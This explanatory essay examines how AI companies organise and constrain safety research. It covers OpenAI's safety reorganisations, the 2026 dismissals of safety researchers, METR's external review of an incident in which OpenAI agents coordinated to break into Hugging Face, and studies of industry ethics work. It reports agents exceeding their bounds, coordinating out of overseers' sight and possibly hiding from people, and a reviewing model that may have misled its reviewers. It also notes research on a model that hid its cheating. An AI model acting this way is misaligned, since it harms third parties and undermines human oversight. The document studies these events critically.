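OpenAI merged Superalignment's work into its wider research organisation, and many of the researchers soon left. By August 2024, eight more people had left OpenAI, including the co-founder John Schulman (Fortune, 2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned that April, thought the company was marginalising people who worked on the dangers of very advanced AI.

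A second group, AGI Readiness, studied whether OpenAI and the rest of the world were ready for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Its leader, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024 and the group disbanded. Part of its work went to Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist, but Brundage did not say where the other staff would go (Fortune, 2024).

OpenAI had created the Mission Alignment team a month earlier, under Joshua Achiam, to promote the company's stated mission of making sure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in early 2026 that the team's seven employees had moved to other teams and that Achiam had become "chief futurist", a post he gave up in July. Seven people promoting a mission could not replace Superalignment, a laboratory group of 25, so Gizmodo's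 description of the team as its apparent successor is misleading. Closing the team probably did little to reduce OpenAI's ability to find dangers in models.

The changes of July 2026 mattered more. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, including evaluations of dangerous capabilities, was leaving. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that the safety teams would now answer to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice president of research and safety, with Saachi Jain as interim head of safety systems. Glaese was already head of alignment, so the teams' new boss came from within their field. But one executive now had to weigh safety against research progress, which two people might previously have argued over.

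### The dispute over Preparedness

The last of the groups, Preparedness, had the most direct connection to releases. Aleksander Mądry set it up in 2023 to test models for catastrophic risks before their public release. The following year OpenAI moved him to a different research role, as Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. The team continued, and in February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run it.

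In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July and divided its duties among existing teams, with separate people responsible for biological risks and for hacking. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself all reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

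The two accounts are closer than they sound. Both describe senior staff who each look after one kind of risk, and nobody appears to have lost a job. They differ on whether those people still form a team. Scandinaro moved to work on self-improving AI, one of the three areas on OpenAI's list, so by the company's description Scandinaro may still belong to Preparedness. But "split up" is probably the fairest description, because the group isn't the same now that its head has taken over one of its subjects and the others have their own leaders.

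Outsiders could easily read too much into the departures around this time, which were not limited to people who might slow OpenAI down. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed the heads of safety and ethics among those who had left, but also the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and one source called the exits an overdue clearing-out of weak leaders. But CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* cited a Financial Times source who described "a bubbling sense of anxiety" about whether the company was paying enough attention. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers in October for what it called a breach of trust.

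### Another 20%, and other weak figures

A different 20% figure appeared in August 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explained that the company was strengthening its safeguards because of the Hugging Face break-in and early signs that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks that month and also started a new monitoring system for its riskiest work. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers and that OpenAI will not pass this cost on to customers.

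Monitoring uses a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored, so if that work takes up a tenth of OpenAI's chips, monitoring it takes another 2%. This share is still harder to erode than the 2023 promise, because it grows with the work and nobody has to ask for it every quarter, though OpenAI could reduce it by deciding that less of its work is risky. Its purpose is also narrower than that of Superalignment, which was supposed to prepare for models that don't exist yet. Monitors catch misbehaviour in the models OpenAI has now, so the computing power has gone where Altman and Brockman wanted it to go in 2024.

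OpenAI also moved staff to security and alignment after the break-in. Staff counts are no easier to interpret than shares of computing power. Anthropic's 5.2% for security staff doesn't measure the size of its safety staff, because protecting a model's weights from theft is different work from finding out whether the model is dangerous. People who assess risks at OpenAI are now spread across several teams, so a count there would depend even more on whom the company chose to include. It also wouldn't show whether those people had enough chips to do their work, and a shortage of chips was Superalignment's complaint.

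### Separate teams and embedded ones

The reorganisations reflect a disagreement about where safety staff should sit. A separate team can set its own standards of evidence and work on problems that no launch depends on. It also gives outsiders somebody to hold responsible. The Next Web argued that under the old arrangement, a named team made the decisions about catastrophic risk, and regulators, reporters and OpenAI's own staff could identify that team as responsible afterwards.

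Such a team is also easy to ignore. Its warnings may be filed without anyone acting on them, and the people who write its assessments may not know the models as well as the engineers do. Superalignment's independence meant little because the executives who set every other team's budget also set its budget.

OpenAI's leaders prefer to integrate safety work with model and product development. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wanted safety to have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (2026). The idea has merit, even if it also serves as an excuse for cutting a team. Holmes's *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* (2024) took it seriously, while granting that critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would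 give safety enough priority. Someone who is present when engineers choose a training signal can object while it is still easy to change. The rule against penalising written reasoning supports integration, because OpenAI's researchers, including the chief scientist, published the evidence for that rule ten months after the company broke up Superalignment.

But product managers tend to judge the work of staff who sit among product teams. OpenAI's Model Behavior team was close enough to the product for its doubts about the April 2025 update, which made the model flatter users, to be heard, but it had no veto. The 2026 arrangement differs in putting safety under research rather than the product organisation, so safety staff may feel more pressure to keep a training run going than to raise daily use.

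The events of that summer don't clearly favour either structure. Preparedness was still a single team in May, June and early July, when OpenAI's staff repeatedly let the escaping agents carry on. The costly pause came in August, after the split, but it is weak evidence for integration because OpenAI had by then learned that its agents had broken into another company, which would have made staff more cautious under any structure. A reorganisation could in principle separate the effects of power from those of institutional logic, by giving the same people more or less authority over the same kind of decision. Here the people, the models and the stakes all changed within weeks, and the published accounts describe who reports to whom but not who can stop a release.

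Dividing risks by subject also makes it easier for one group to miss what another knows, as OpenAI's leaders did with the agents' message board. If agents both hack and coordinate with each other, each specialist could see only part of the risk, and Jain, to whom they all report, would have to combine what they know.

A company can also combine the two, as Anthropic did in 2025 when one team tested its models and another wrote a critical review of the results. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a different approach. In November 2026 the company invited four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) to examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. Assessors with another employer can keep their own standards and still see what staff see. But they work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises,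 so they depend on the company for access and presumably for computing power, as Superalignment did.

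## Disputes over what safety researchers may tell outsiders

Outside assessors learn little about a company's models unless its employees talk to them. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff over how they had handled information. One of the three had been the company's technical contact for outside assessors.

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1942 that scientists treat findings as common property, which lets others check them. Companies, by contrast, expect employees to keep what they learn at work confidential unless someone with authority releases it. Safety researchers at an AI company face both norms, which conflict most when a finding concerns the employer's own product.

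### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of how its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Korbak dealt with METR, the independent evaluator that OpenAI had asked to study the break-in. Korbak and Balesni had also led the 2025 paper that asked developers to keep models' written reasoning readable, and Balesni was still working on OpenAI's commitments in that area. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

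The three gave different accounts of why they lost their jobs. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, orally but not in writing, that the problem was how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. A security guard took his badge and walked him out. Wang wrote that OpenAI said it had fired her for opening an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access to it for recruiting, and she asked the IT department to remove that access when she no longer needed it, but IT never finished doing so. Balesni made a claim about the company's motive, writing that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

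CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company's statement of 9 October that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it didn't specify the violations or connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face case. Korbak's account directly conflicts with that last point.

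The day before, the three had published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They denied telling The Information about the concerns over monitoring Astra and denied any improper dealings with METR. ABC News reports that, according to the letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. The three urged OpenAI to keep its models monitorable and to honour its promise to embed outside assessors. They feared that the company would use their dismissal to end or restrict METR's work, and they wrote that colleagues were now afraid to speak up.

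More details came out later in the month. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, writes that OpenAI had reportedly checked the three researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), OpenAI suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert. The dismissals came after the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a room where executives met, so the company already had reason to worry about leaks.

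Greenblatt was one of the three investigators OpenAI had let in to study the break-in, so the company had recently shown him confidential material. But permission to read transcripts from one incident hardly extends to the design of a new model. The disappearing messages are also ambiguous. People who work on security often use them out of habit, but the messages leave no record that an employer could use to prove a leak or an employee could use to disprove one.

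OpenAI has not disclosed what information it thinks left the company, which policies the three broke, or how it came to examine their phones. The two sides may disagree less about what happened than about who decides what is sensitive. The researchers say they never gave outsiders confidential information, and the letter describes Balesni editing materials so that he could share them. If OpenAI's policy leaves the decision about what is sensitive to someone else, an employee could break it without revealing anything important. Alternatively, the material may have been valuable, or the policy may have been a pretext. Wang's case may be different, since opening a colleague's email doesn't disclose anything to an outsider.

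In a similar dispute in April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on reasoning and had spent time on the safety team, for alleged leaking. The Information noted that it wasn't clear what they had leaked. Aschenbrenner later told an interviewer that the alleged leak was a brainstorming document about safety and security, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comments after removing what he thought was sensitive. He said OpenAI objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. By his account, he assumed that researchers could ask peers for comments on a redacted draft, much as Balesni seems to have done, but OpenAI disagreed.

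Twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI about the 2026 case on 29 October. They asked the company to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to explain by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and why that was grounds for dismissal. OpenAI included METR among the outside assessors it invited in November, so one of the researchers' fears has not come true so far. But METR's access doesn't show that employees now talk to its staff as openly as Korbak did.

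### What the law lets employees say

Two years earlier, employees had asked for more freedom to disclose risks. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) describes an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", signed by current and former employees of OpenAI and two people from Google DeepMind, about half of them anonymously. The signers wanted companies to promise not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". This was a modest request, since employees would still be expected to try internal channels first.

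Two changes since then have widened what staff can say. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After the news site Vox reported on the agreements, the company released most former employees from them. A California law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers from punishing employees who work on the most serious risks if they report a substantial danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company who can investigate it.

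A researcher who messages a colleague at another organisation, or sends a draft to METR without permission, is using none of these channels. The law protects employees who report a danger to an official, but most findings in safety research are uncertain results that the researcher wants somebody competent to look at. An employee's freedom to discuss those results with outsiders still depends on company policy.

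### What six days on site could establish

The review Korbak had helped with shows what a company may permit when it invites outsiders in. METR sent two staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and hired Greenblatt from Redwood. OpenAI had planned to host them on its premises for two days at the end of July, but invited them back twice in August, for six days in all. Greenblatt and the METR researchers published their report on 26 August, including an unusually detailed account of the terms.

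OpenAI and the reviewers agreed on seven questions. Six were about the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid anything, and how they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the hacking test had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI also set the period, from 26 June to 13 July.

| Matter | What the terms allowed |
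|---|---|
| What the agents did on the message board | About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files |
| How the prototype would behave in other situations | No access to the model, which OpenAI said it had also withdrawn from its own researchers |
| How training had produced the behaviour | Outside the agreed questions |
| Whether it belonged to a wider pattern | Outside the agreed questions |
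| How OpenAI investigated, and whether its safeguards and planned fixes would work | Outside the agreed questions |

The review is strong on the first matter. The reviewers could partly check OpenAI's selection by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity. Readers can therefore be fairly confident in the findings that about 700 agents joined the attack and that many recognised it as out of bounds.

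Their claims about what did not happen are weaker. They found only rare and mild signs of agents trying to hide from people, but the transcripts often ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text a model processes), too long for anyone to read. They had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They noticed that Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

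The review barely covers OpenAI's management. The warnings of late May and 19 July fell outside the agreed period, and the reviewers had no mandate to ask how staff had handled the two warnings in between. They talked in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers about the agents and the data, but not about management. They didn't see OpenAI's own report before it came out. The public therefore has to rely on OpenAI and advisers it engaged for an account of the company's conduct. One of these advisers, the security firm CrowdStrike, helped validate key findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. At the end of October, news came that OpenAI's new monitors had flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead in a replay of the events. No outside reviewer has been able to check that figure under these terms.

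The findings also depended on how much data the company handed over. On the first visits the reviewers worked with some 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out gaps in two private drafts, OpenAI invited them back and supplied about 1,000 more. Jackson and Ford quote Greenblatt's remark that the reviewers' understanding of the affair "shifted greatly" on the last visit. If the review had ended after the planned two days, even a careful and honest team would have published a rather different account. OpenAI deserves credit for continuing to add data, which the terms didn't require it to do.

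OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text, and it also commented on emphasis and tone. METR took no fee but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. Greenblatt and the METR researchers also knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outside reviewers, which puts pressure on any reviewer who needs to be invited back. They admit that this influenced some judgement calls in the drafting, although they stand by their conclusions.

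Jackson and Ford praised OpenAI for bringing in respected researchers, but objected that the company had decided "who the investigators were and what they saw". According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that companies log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. A stronger mandate can produce a record that outsiders can check. Vaughan could correct the presidential commission's account of the Challenger disaster years later because the commission and NASA had left their documents and interviews for others to read. OpenAI has not released enough for anyone to do the same for the summer of 2026.

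### Google and "Stochastic Parrots"

In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, wrote a paper with the linguist Emily Bender and others about the risks of large language models. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* argued that training such models uses a lot of energy, that their training data are too large for anyone to document and contain prejudices from the internet, and that people mistake fluent text for understanding. Google was already using language models in its search engine.

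That November a manager told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take Google employees' names off it. Gebru asked who had objected and why, and offered to agree on a leaving date if Google would not meet certain conditions. Google replied on 2 December that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect. Gebru has always said that Google fired her.

Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that the paper had gone to internal review a day before the deadline instead of two weeks before, and that it left out too much recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Those are fair criticisms, and a few added paragraphs could have answered them. But Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, wrote that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. If that was the normal practice, Google held an unflattering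 paper to a standard it didn't apply to others.

The dispute is useful for comparison because the paper contained no secrets. It drew mainly on published research, so Google could not justify holding it back on grounds of security, privacy or misuse, and could object only to its quality or its message. Reuters reported later that month that Google had introduced an extra review for "sensitive topics", which required researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff, and that a manager had told researchers working on one paper to "strike a positive tone". Gebru's departure was therefore probably about more than a deadline.

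Thousands of people, many of them Google employees, signed a letter of protest. The paper still came out in March 2021, by which time Google had also dismissed Mitchell. She had reportedly used a program to search her own messages for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru, and Google accused her of moving confidential documents out of the company. As at OpenAI in 2026, a dispute about research ended in an accusation about the handling of information, and outsiders could not check whether the accusation was true.

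### Papers that nobody writes

Google's AI researchers later came under broader restrictions. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with seven current and former research scientists at Google DeepMind, that the laboratory had tightened its review of publications. It now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. A current researcher told the newspaper that the company had blocked a paper showing Google's Gemini model to be less capable or less safe than rivals. A former researcher said the company had also blocked a paper on vulnerabilities in ChatGPT because the paper might look like an attack on OpenAI.

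The general tightening is well supported, since several people described it and a person close to DeepMind defended it. The claims about particular papers rest on one anonymous source each. The person close to DeepMind denied that it blocks papers on security flaws, and DeepMind says it publishes them after warning the developer. The review did not stop safety research in general. DeepMind published a long paper on the safety of artificial general intelligence that same week, and Google later disclosed that it had accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning. A company doesn't need a safety reason to embargo methods that competitors could copy, but a rule that stopped unfavourable comparisons would be harder to justify.

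Wired reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to jobs and the economy, and that at least two members of its economic research team had left partly for that reason. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company. OpenAI replied that the team, under its chief economist Ronnie Chatterji, does rigorous work on both the benefits of AI and the disruption it may cause. In September 2025 the company did publish a large study of how people use ChatGPT, and Cunningham was a co-author.

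Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued in an internal message that OpenAI should build solutions and not merely publish research on difficult subjects, because it puts AI into the world and is responsible for the results. This is a serious position, since an engineer who finds a fault is expected to fix it. But applied to publication, it favours problems for which the company already has a solution. If research found that AI will eliminate a certain kind of job and there was no known remedy, governments would need to hear about it early.

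Kwon's argument also helps explain why outsiders seldom see a blocked paper. The person close to DeepMind told the Financial Times that the new rules were partly for the researchers' benefit, because they had been frustrated by spending months on work that the company then refused to release. Once researchers know what will be approved, they choose their topics accordingly, and the company doesn't have to forbid anything. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo described something similar at OpenAI. He told Fortune that there was a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish about the risks of very advanced AI, and that communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was fit to publish. OpenAI did not respond. Kokotajlo had already resigned over the company's direction, and a chilling effect is very hard to measure because it mostly results in papers that are never written.

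### Good reasons for secrecy, and how to recognise them

Some secrecy protects the public. A description of an unrepaired software flaw helps attackers, which is why OpenAI told the maker of its package server about the flaw its agents had used. Conversations with suicidal users are private. Anthropic left some thresholds and results out of what it published about its biological weapons tests on Claude Opus 4 because they might help someone build a weapon. Protecting a model's weights means watching the employees who have access to them, so a company that took safety very seriously might well have stricter rules about phones and messages than one that didn't. Confidentiality can therefore be part of the logic of safety research as well as of product work. Scientists who work on dangerous viruses or software flaws have long accepted limits on what they publish.

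The same fact can be sensitive for both commercial and safety reasons. The design of GPT-6 Astra is a commercial secret because rivals would like to copy its efficiency. If looped designs make models' reasoning harder to read, publishing the details might also spread the danger. But outside researchers need some of those details to judge how much the design weakens monitoring. An executive and an employee could therefore both sincerely cite safety, the executive for keeping the design secret and the employee for discussing it.

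Outsiders who cannot see what a company withheld can still infer something about its motive from the kind of information it cut. Attackers need methods, such as the working steps of an attack, while the public mostly needs the conclusion. A company concerned about security or misuse should therefore withhold the methods but publish the result, and it should disclose more once the flaw has been repaired. If it withholds the conclusion, or publishes comparisons between models only when its own model wins, it is more likely to be protecting its product. The reported block on the Gemini paper would fit this pattern, if it happened as described, because a finding that one model is less safe than another gives an attacker very little help.

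METR's report shows a better method, which is to have an independent reviewer read the material and say whether the omissions affect the conclusions. OpenAI let the reviewers print only 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, although their private report had more than 100. It did so to protect its intellectual property rather than the public. But the reviewers marked the passages they had paraphrased and said that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Readers can accept commercial secrecy on those terms, as long as the reviewer is free to say when an omission matters.

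No independent reader of that kind has reported on the dismissals. Such a reader would need to see the policies, the materials Balesni edited, and whatever is left of the Signal chats, and then say whether anyone outside the company had learned something OpenAI had a good reason to protect. New Mexico asked for a monitor at Meta who could receive confidential reports from employees, but the judge refused. The lawmakers' questions come closest at OpenAI, but they went to the company, which can again choose what to answer. If the messages have disappeared, even an investigator with full access may have to rely on what the four people in the chats remember.

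## What interviews and counts of papers show across companies

All seven cases come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and outsiders learned of most of them because something had gone wrong. Researchers have also looked for patterns across many companies by interviewing staff, counting published papers and scoring safety policies. The interviews fit the two-logics account better than most of the cases do. But nearly all the people interviewed worked on ethics or fairness, not on the dangers of the most capable models.

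### Three early studies and a review of 161

The early interview studies describe the industry before chatbots became its main product, so they are now mostly of historical interest. In *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) drew on fieldwork and on interviews with 17 people who had taken on responsibility for ethics at large technology companies, mostly as part of their job. They found three beliefs that shaped decisions across the industry: that the most talented people should decide, that technology can solve social problems, and that the market rewards the best solutions. They call these beliefs logics, but the study supports the two-logics account less than the word suggests, because ethics staff largely worked within the same beliefs as everyone else, looking for checklists and software tools and trying not to hurt profits.

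*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) is based on interviews in late 2019 with 26 people at 19 organisations. Eleven of them volunteered for responsible AI work on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone. Most said their organisations acted only under outside pressure, such as bad press. Some got attention in meetings by asking what would happen if ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, found out.

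*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) is based on 25 interviews, four of them with machine-learning staff who did not specialise in responsible AI, and about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars. Colleagues were mostly friendly to the ethics staff, but product managers controlled the time and money, and companies rewarded launches and growth. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships that ethics staff depended on. One intern had three bosses in three months. The researchers also asked ten product managers they knew at big technology companies whether their employer had a responsible-AI team. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team.

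The most recent overview, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), is much larger, covering 161 studies of industry staff published between 2019 and August 2025. It reports real progress. Companies now have specialised jobs in responsible AI, many teams routinely test for unfair treatment, and some staff have good documentation among their performance targets. In one of the studies, Vaast went back in 2023 to the 26 people interviewed in 2020, and they thought their industry had come to take ethics more seriously.

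Even so, more than 120 of the 161 papers, from the earliest to the latest, mention that companies give this work a lower priority than the rest of AI development. If managers had neglected it mainly because they didn't know about the problems, the complaint should have become less common as awareness grew. The figure is less reliable than it looks because it counts papers, not companies, and most of the papers rely on what staff told an interviewer. Only three studies used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch people at work, and only two ran controlled experiments.

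### Who has to prove what

Ali and colleagues' interviews contain a good example of the double standard that would distinguish a product logic from ordinary caution about weak evidence. Some product teams acted on a hunch that making a model fairer would make it less accurate or reduce revenue. An employee the study calls Dave often had to deal with this worry, but hadn't seen the suggested changes make models worse in practice.

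Ethics staff had to meet a much higher standard. James, an intern at a company that depended on user engagement, worked on a team that studied whether to add some friction to its products. The team had to show that the company would "lose more money" by leaving the products alone than by slowing them down. James never saw evidence strong enough to show this, and without it the company kept pursuing engagement.

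If uncertainty were the only reason, managers would have discounted both kinds of guess. But this evidence comes almost entirely from the people who lost the arguments. A product manager might remember Dave's suggestions differently, or might have seen an earlier fairness fix go badly.

Power also explains a good deal. The ethics staff could advise, but most could not require a change before a launch. Several envied colleagues in privacy and security, whose checks were a formal part of the process. Privacy work is a useful comparison because it has to fit the same launch schedule. Deng and colleagues found four surveys that asked practitioners to rank their concerns. Privacy came first in all four, which they attribute to the strong influence of privacy law. Legal penalties raise *H* in the inequality *p* × *H* > *C*, and they also give someone inside the company the authority to insist on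 changes. Managers who respond to privacy law in this way may just be weighing costs, as the self-interest explanation predicts.

### Translating a harm into something the company counts

Staff without authority have to persuade, and they often do it by describing a harm in terms the company already cares about. If a medical chatbot gives worse advice to people who write poor English, an employee could report this as a three-point gap in accuracy, a possible lawsuit, or a chance to win more users abroad. All three may be true, and any of them may get the problem fixed, but each leaves out part of what was wrong.

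A metric can leave out important information. The three-point gap, for example, doesn't show whether the bad answers concerned headaches or heart attacks. Rakova and colleagues' interviewees described trying to fit their work to measures of clicks, new users or churn (the rate at which customers leave), and some thought a misleading metric was worse than none. When one of Ali and colleagues' interviewees recommended tools for measuring fairness, engineers asked whether the target was 80% or 85%. Often nobody could say, because the answer depended on what fairness meant for that model. People can also pick the metric that suits them. Deng and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that their model was fair.

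Legal and reputational risk gets the attention of senior people. One of Metcalf and colleagues' interviewees said that ethics "never makes you money but ethics can save you a lot of money". But under this argument, a harm matters only as much as it might cost the company. If no law protects patients with poor English, or if they never find out that the advice was bad, the argument fails even though they are no better off. Nick Clegg's warning about Meta's companion chatbots appealed partly to the company's reputation, but most of Meta's restrictions came after the bad publicity.

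The friendliest way to present ethical concerns to product teams is as matters of product quality. An interviewee called Kate avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" with product teams and offered to help them make a better product. This works well for faults that annoy customers, but it is useless when the right decision is not to build the product. Several of Ali and colleagues' interviewees remembered a case where the best remedy was to leave AI out of a feature. At a workshop that Rakova and colleagues held, several groups wanted people at many levels to have the power to veto an AI system. They thought a veto had to be final, because otherwise other considerations could override it.

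Deng and colleagues add that, in some companies, work on explaining a model's decisions gained support once clients asked for it. They also report a warning from several of the studies that staff who rely too heavily on profit as an argument may turn responsible AI into a branding exercise. If a company does this work because it is good for business, it has no reason to continue when that changes.

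Translation can also preserve most of what matters. Once OpenAI had a score for sycophancy, it greatly reduced the flattery that its testers had only sensed, so in that case the translation mainly lost time.

### Ethics staff and safety researchers

It is unclear how far these findings apply to researchers who study dangerous capabilities or misaligned models, because the studies recruited few of them. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) reports interviews with 26 AI ethics professionals at eight American companies. The researchers searched LinkedIn for headings such as "AI ethics" and "responsible AI", which would miss most people who call themselves alignment researchers.

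Safety and ethics researchers also collaborate mostly within their own fields. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2026) analysed 6,442 papers from twelve major conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics, and 5% of the papers accounted for over 85% of the links between the two communities.

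Safety researchers at the leading AI companies often have advantages that the ethics staff lacked. They may train the models themselves, their work can become a product feature, and some are senior, like the OpenAI chief scientist who co-wrote the research against penalising a model's written reasoning. But some of their complaints are the same. OpenAI's Superalignment team had to ask for its computing power every quarter, much as Ali and colleagues' interviewees had to ask product teams for money to relabel a dataset. The two groups probably face similar pressure, but with different results.

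### What companies publish

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies and six American universities. They used a language model to help identify 1,178 of these as research on safety or reliability and sort them into eight categories, including alignment, testing and evaluation, and ethics and bias. Company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing, which mostly concern a model before its release. Universities gave much more attention to bias than companies did.

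The study's best-known figure is that only 4% of company papers deal with high-stakes risks in use, such as misinformation, medical advice or persuasion. For universities, the figure was 6%. The 4% is 67 out of 1,527 company papers on generative AI of every kind, not just safety papers. These counts credit each institution only for its share of a paper's authors. Safety and reliability papers make up about 16% of the company total, which makes the 4% less startling.

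The difference between companies and universities depends heavily on the subject. Dividing the study's counts by each group's total output gives the following rates.

| Subject | University papers per 1,000 | Company papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 14.8 | 5.9 |
| Misinformation | 14.8 | 5.2 |
| Finance | 10.1 | 5.9 |
| Made-up facts and coding errors | 7.8 | 15.7 |
| Persuasion, sycophancy, addiction and reward hacking | 4.5 | 3.9 |
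| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Audits, model cards and testing standards | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Copyright | 0.8 | 1.3 |

Companies published at twice the universities' rate on made-up facts and coding errors, which customers notice and which make a product worse. They published much less on misinformation, which often harms people who aren't customers. This pattern fits a product logic, but it also fits self-interest. Some of the counts are tiny (the company rate for persuasion and related subjects rests on six papers), so only the larger differences mean much.

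Strauss and colleagues found these papers by a rough method, searching titles and abstracts for particular words. For example, the title of OpenAI's study of emotional reliance on ChatGPT, which appeared at the very end of the period, contains none of their search terms for risks to users' behaviour. Strauss and colleagues blame the gaps partly on commercial incentives and partly on a philosophy that gives more weight to rare future catastrophes than to present harms. The second cause means that the emphasis on work before release could come from the safety side rather than from product logic, since a safety researcher focused on future models would also write about alignment and neglect today's medical chatbots.

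### Which safety topics pay

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) tried to work out which safety topics companies have reason to pursue. They found 80 papers on developing AI safely that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 39%, was about better ways of using human feedback in training, and another 24% was about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. For each topic, they asked whether the research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation, or make its models more useful.

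Human feedback does well on usefulness. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, but it also taught chatbots to answer questions helpfully, so a company would pay for it even if it had no interest in safety. Three topics had few or no papers and little prospect of more:

- building small demonstrations of deceptive or otherwise worrying models
- designing systems that are safe from the start, for instance with mathematical proofs
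- preventing harm from AI systems that interact with each other

The last topic had no papers. We can't know whether a few papers would have prevented OpenAI's agents from working together to break into Hugging Face two years later, but an analysis of incentives predicted this gap. The prediction about demonstrations was less accurate, because OpenAI published one of the best-known demonstrations in March 2025, an experiment in which a model learned to hide its cheating.

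Delaney and colleagues deliberately left the values of staff and leaders out of their analysis, so it relies almost entirely on self-interest. It predicts much of what companies publish without assuming any conflict of logics, but it cannot explain why a company sometimes pays for research with no obvious return.

### Why papers are a poor measure of work

A company may do a lot of safety work that it never publishes. Delaney and colleagues mention that results can help competitors, that details of a defence can help attackers, and that writing papers takes time. Companies also review what their researchers publish, and some have become stricter since 2023. Strauss and colleagues found that the number of papers from Google DeepMind fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. They think this may reflect deliberate secrecy and the laboratory's move into product work, so the fall doesn't show that DeepMind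 did less research.

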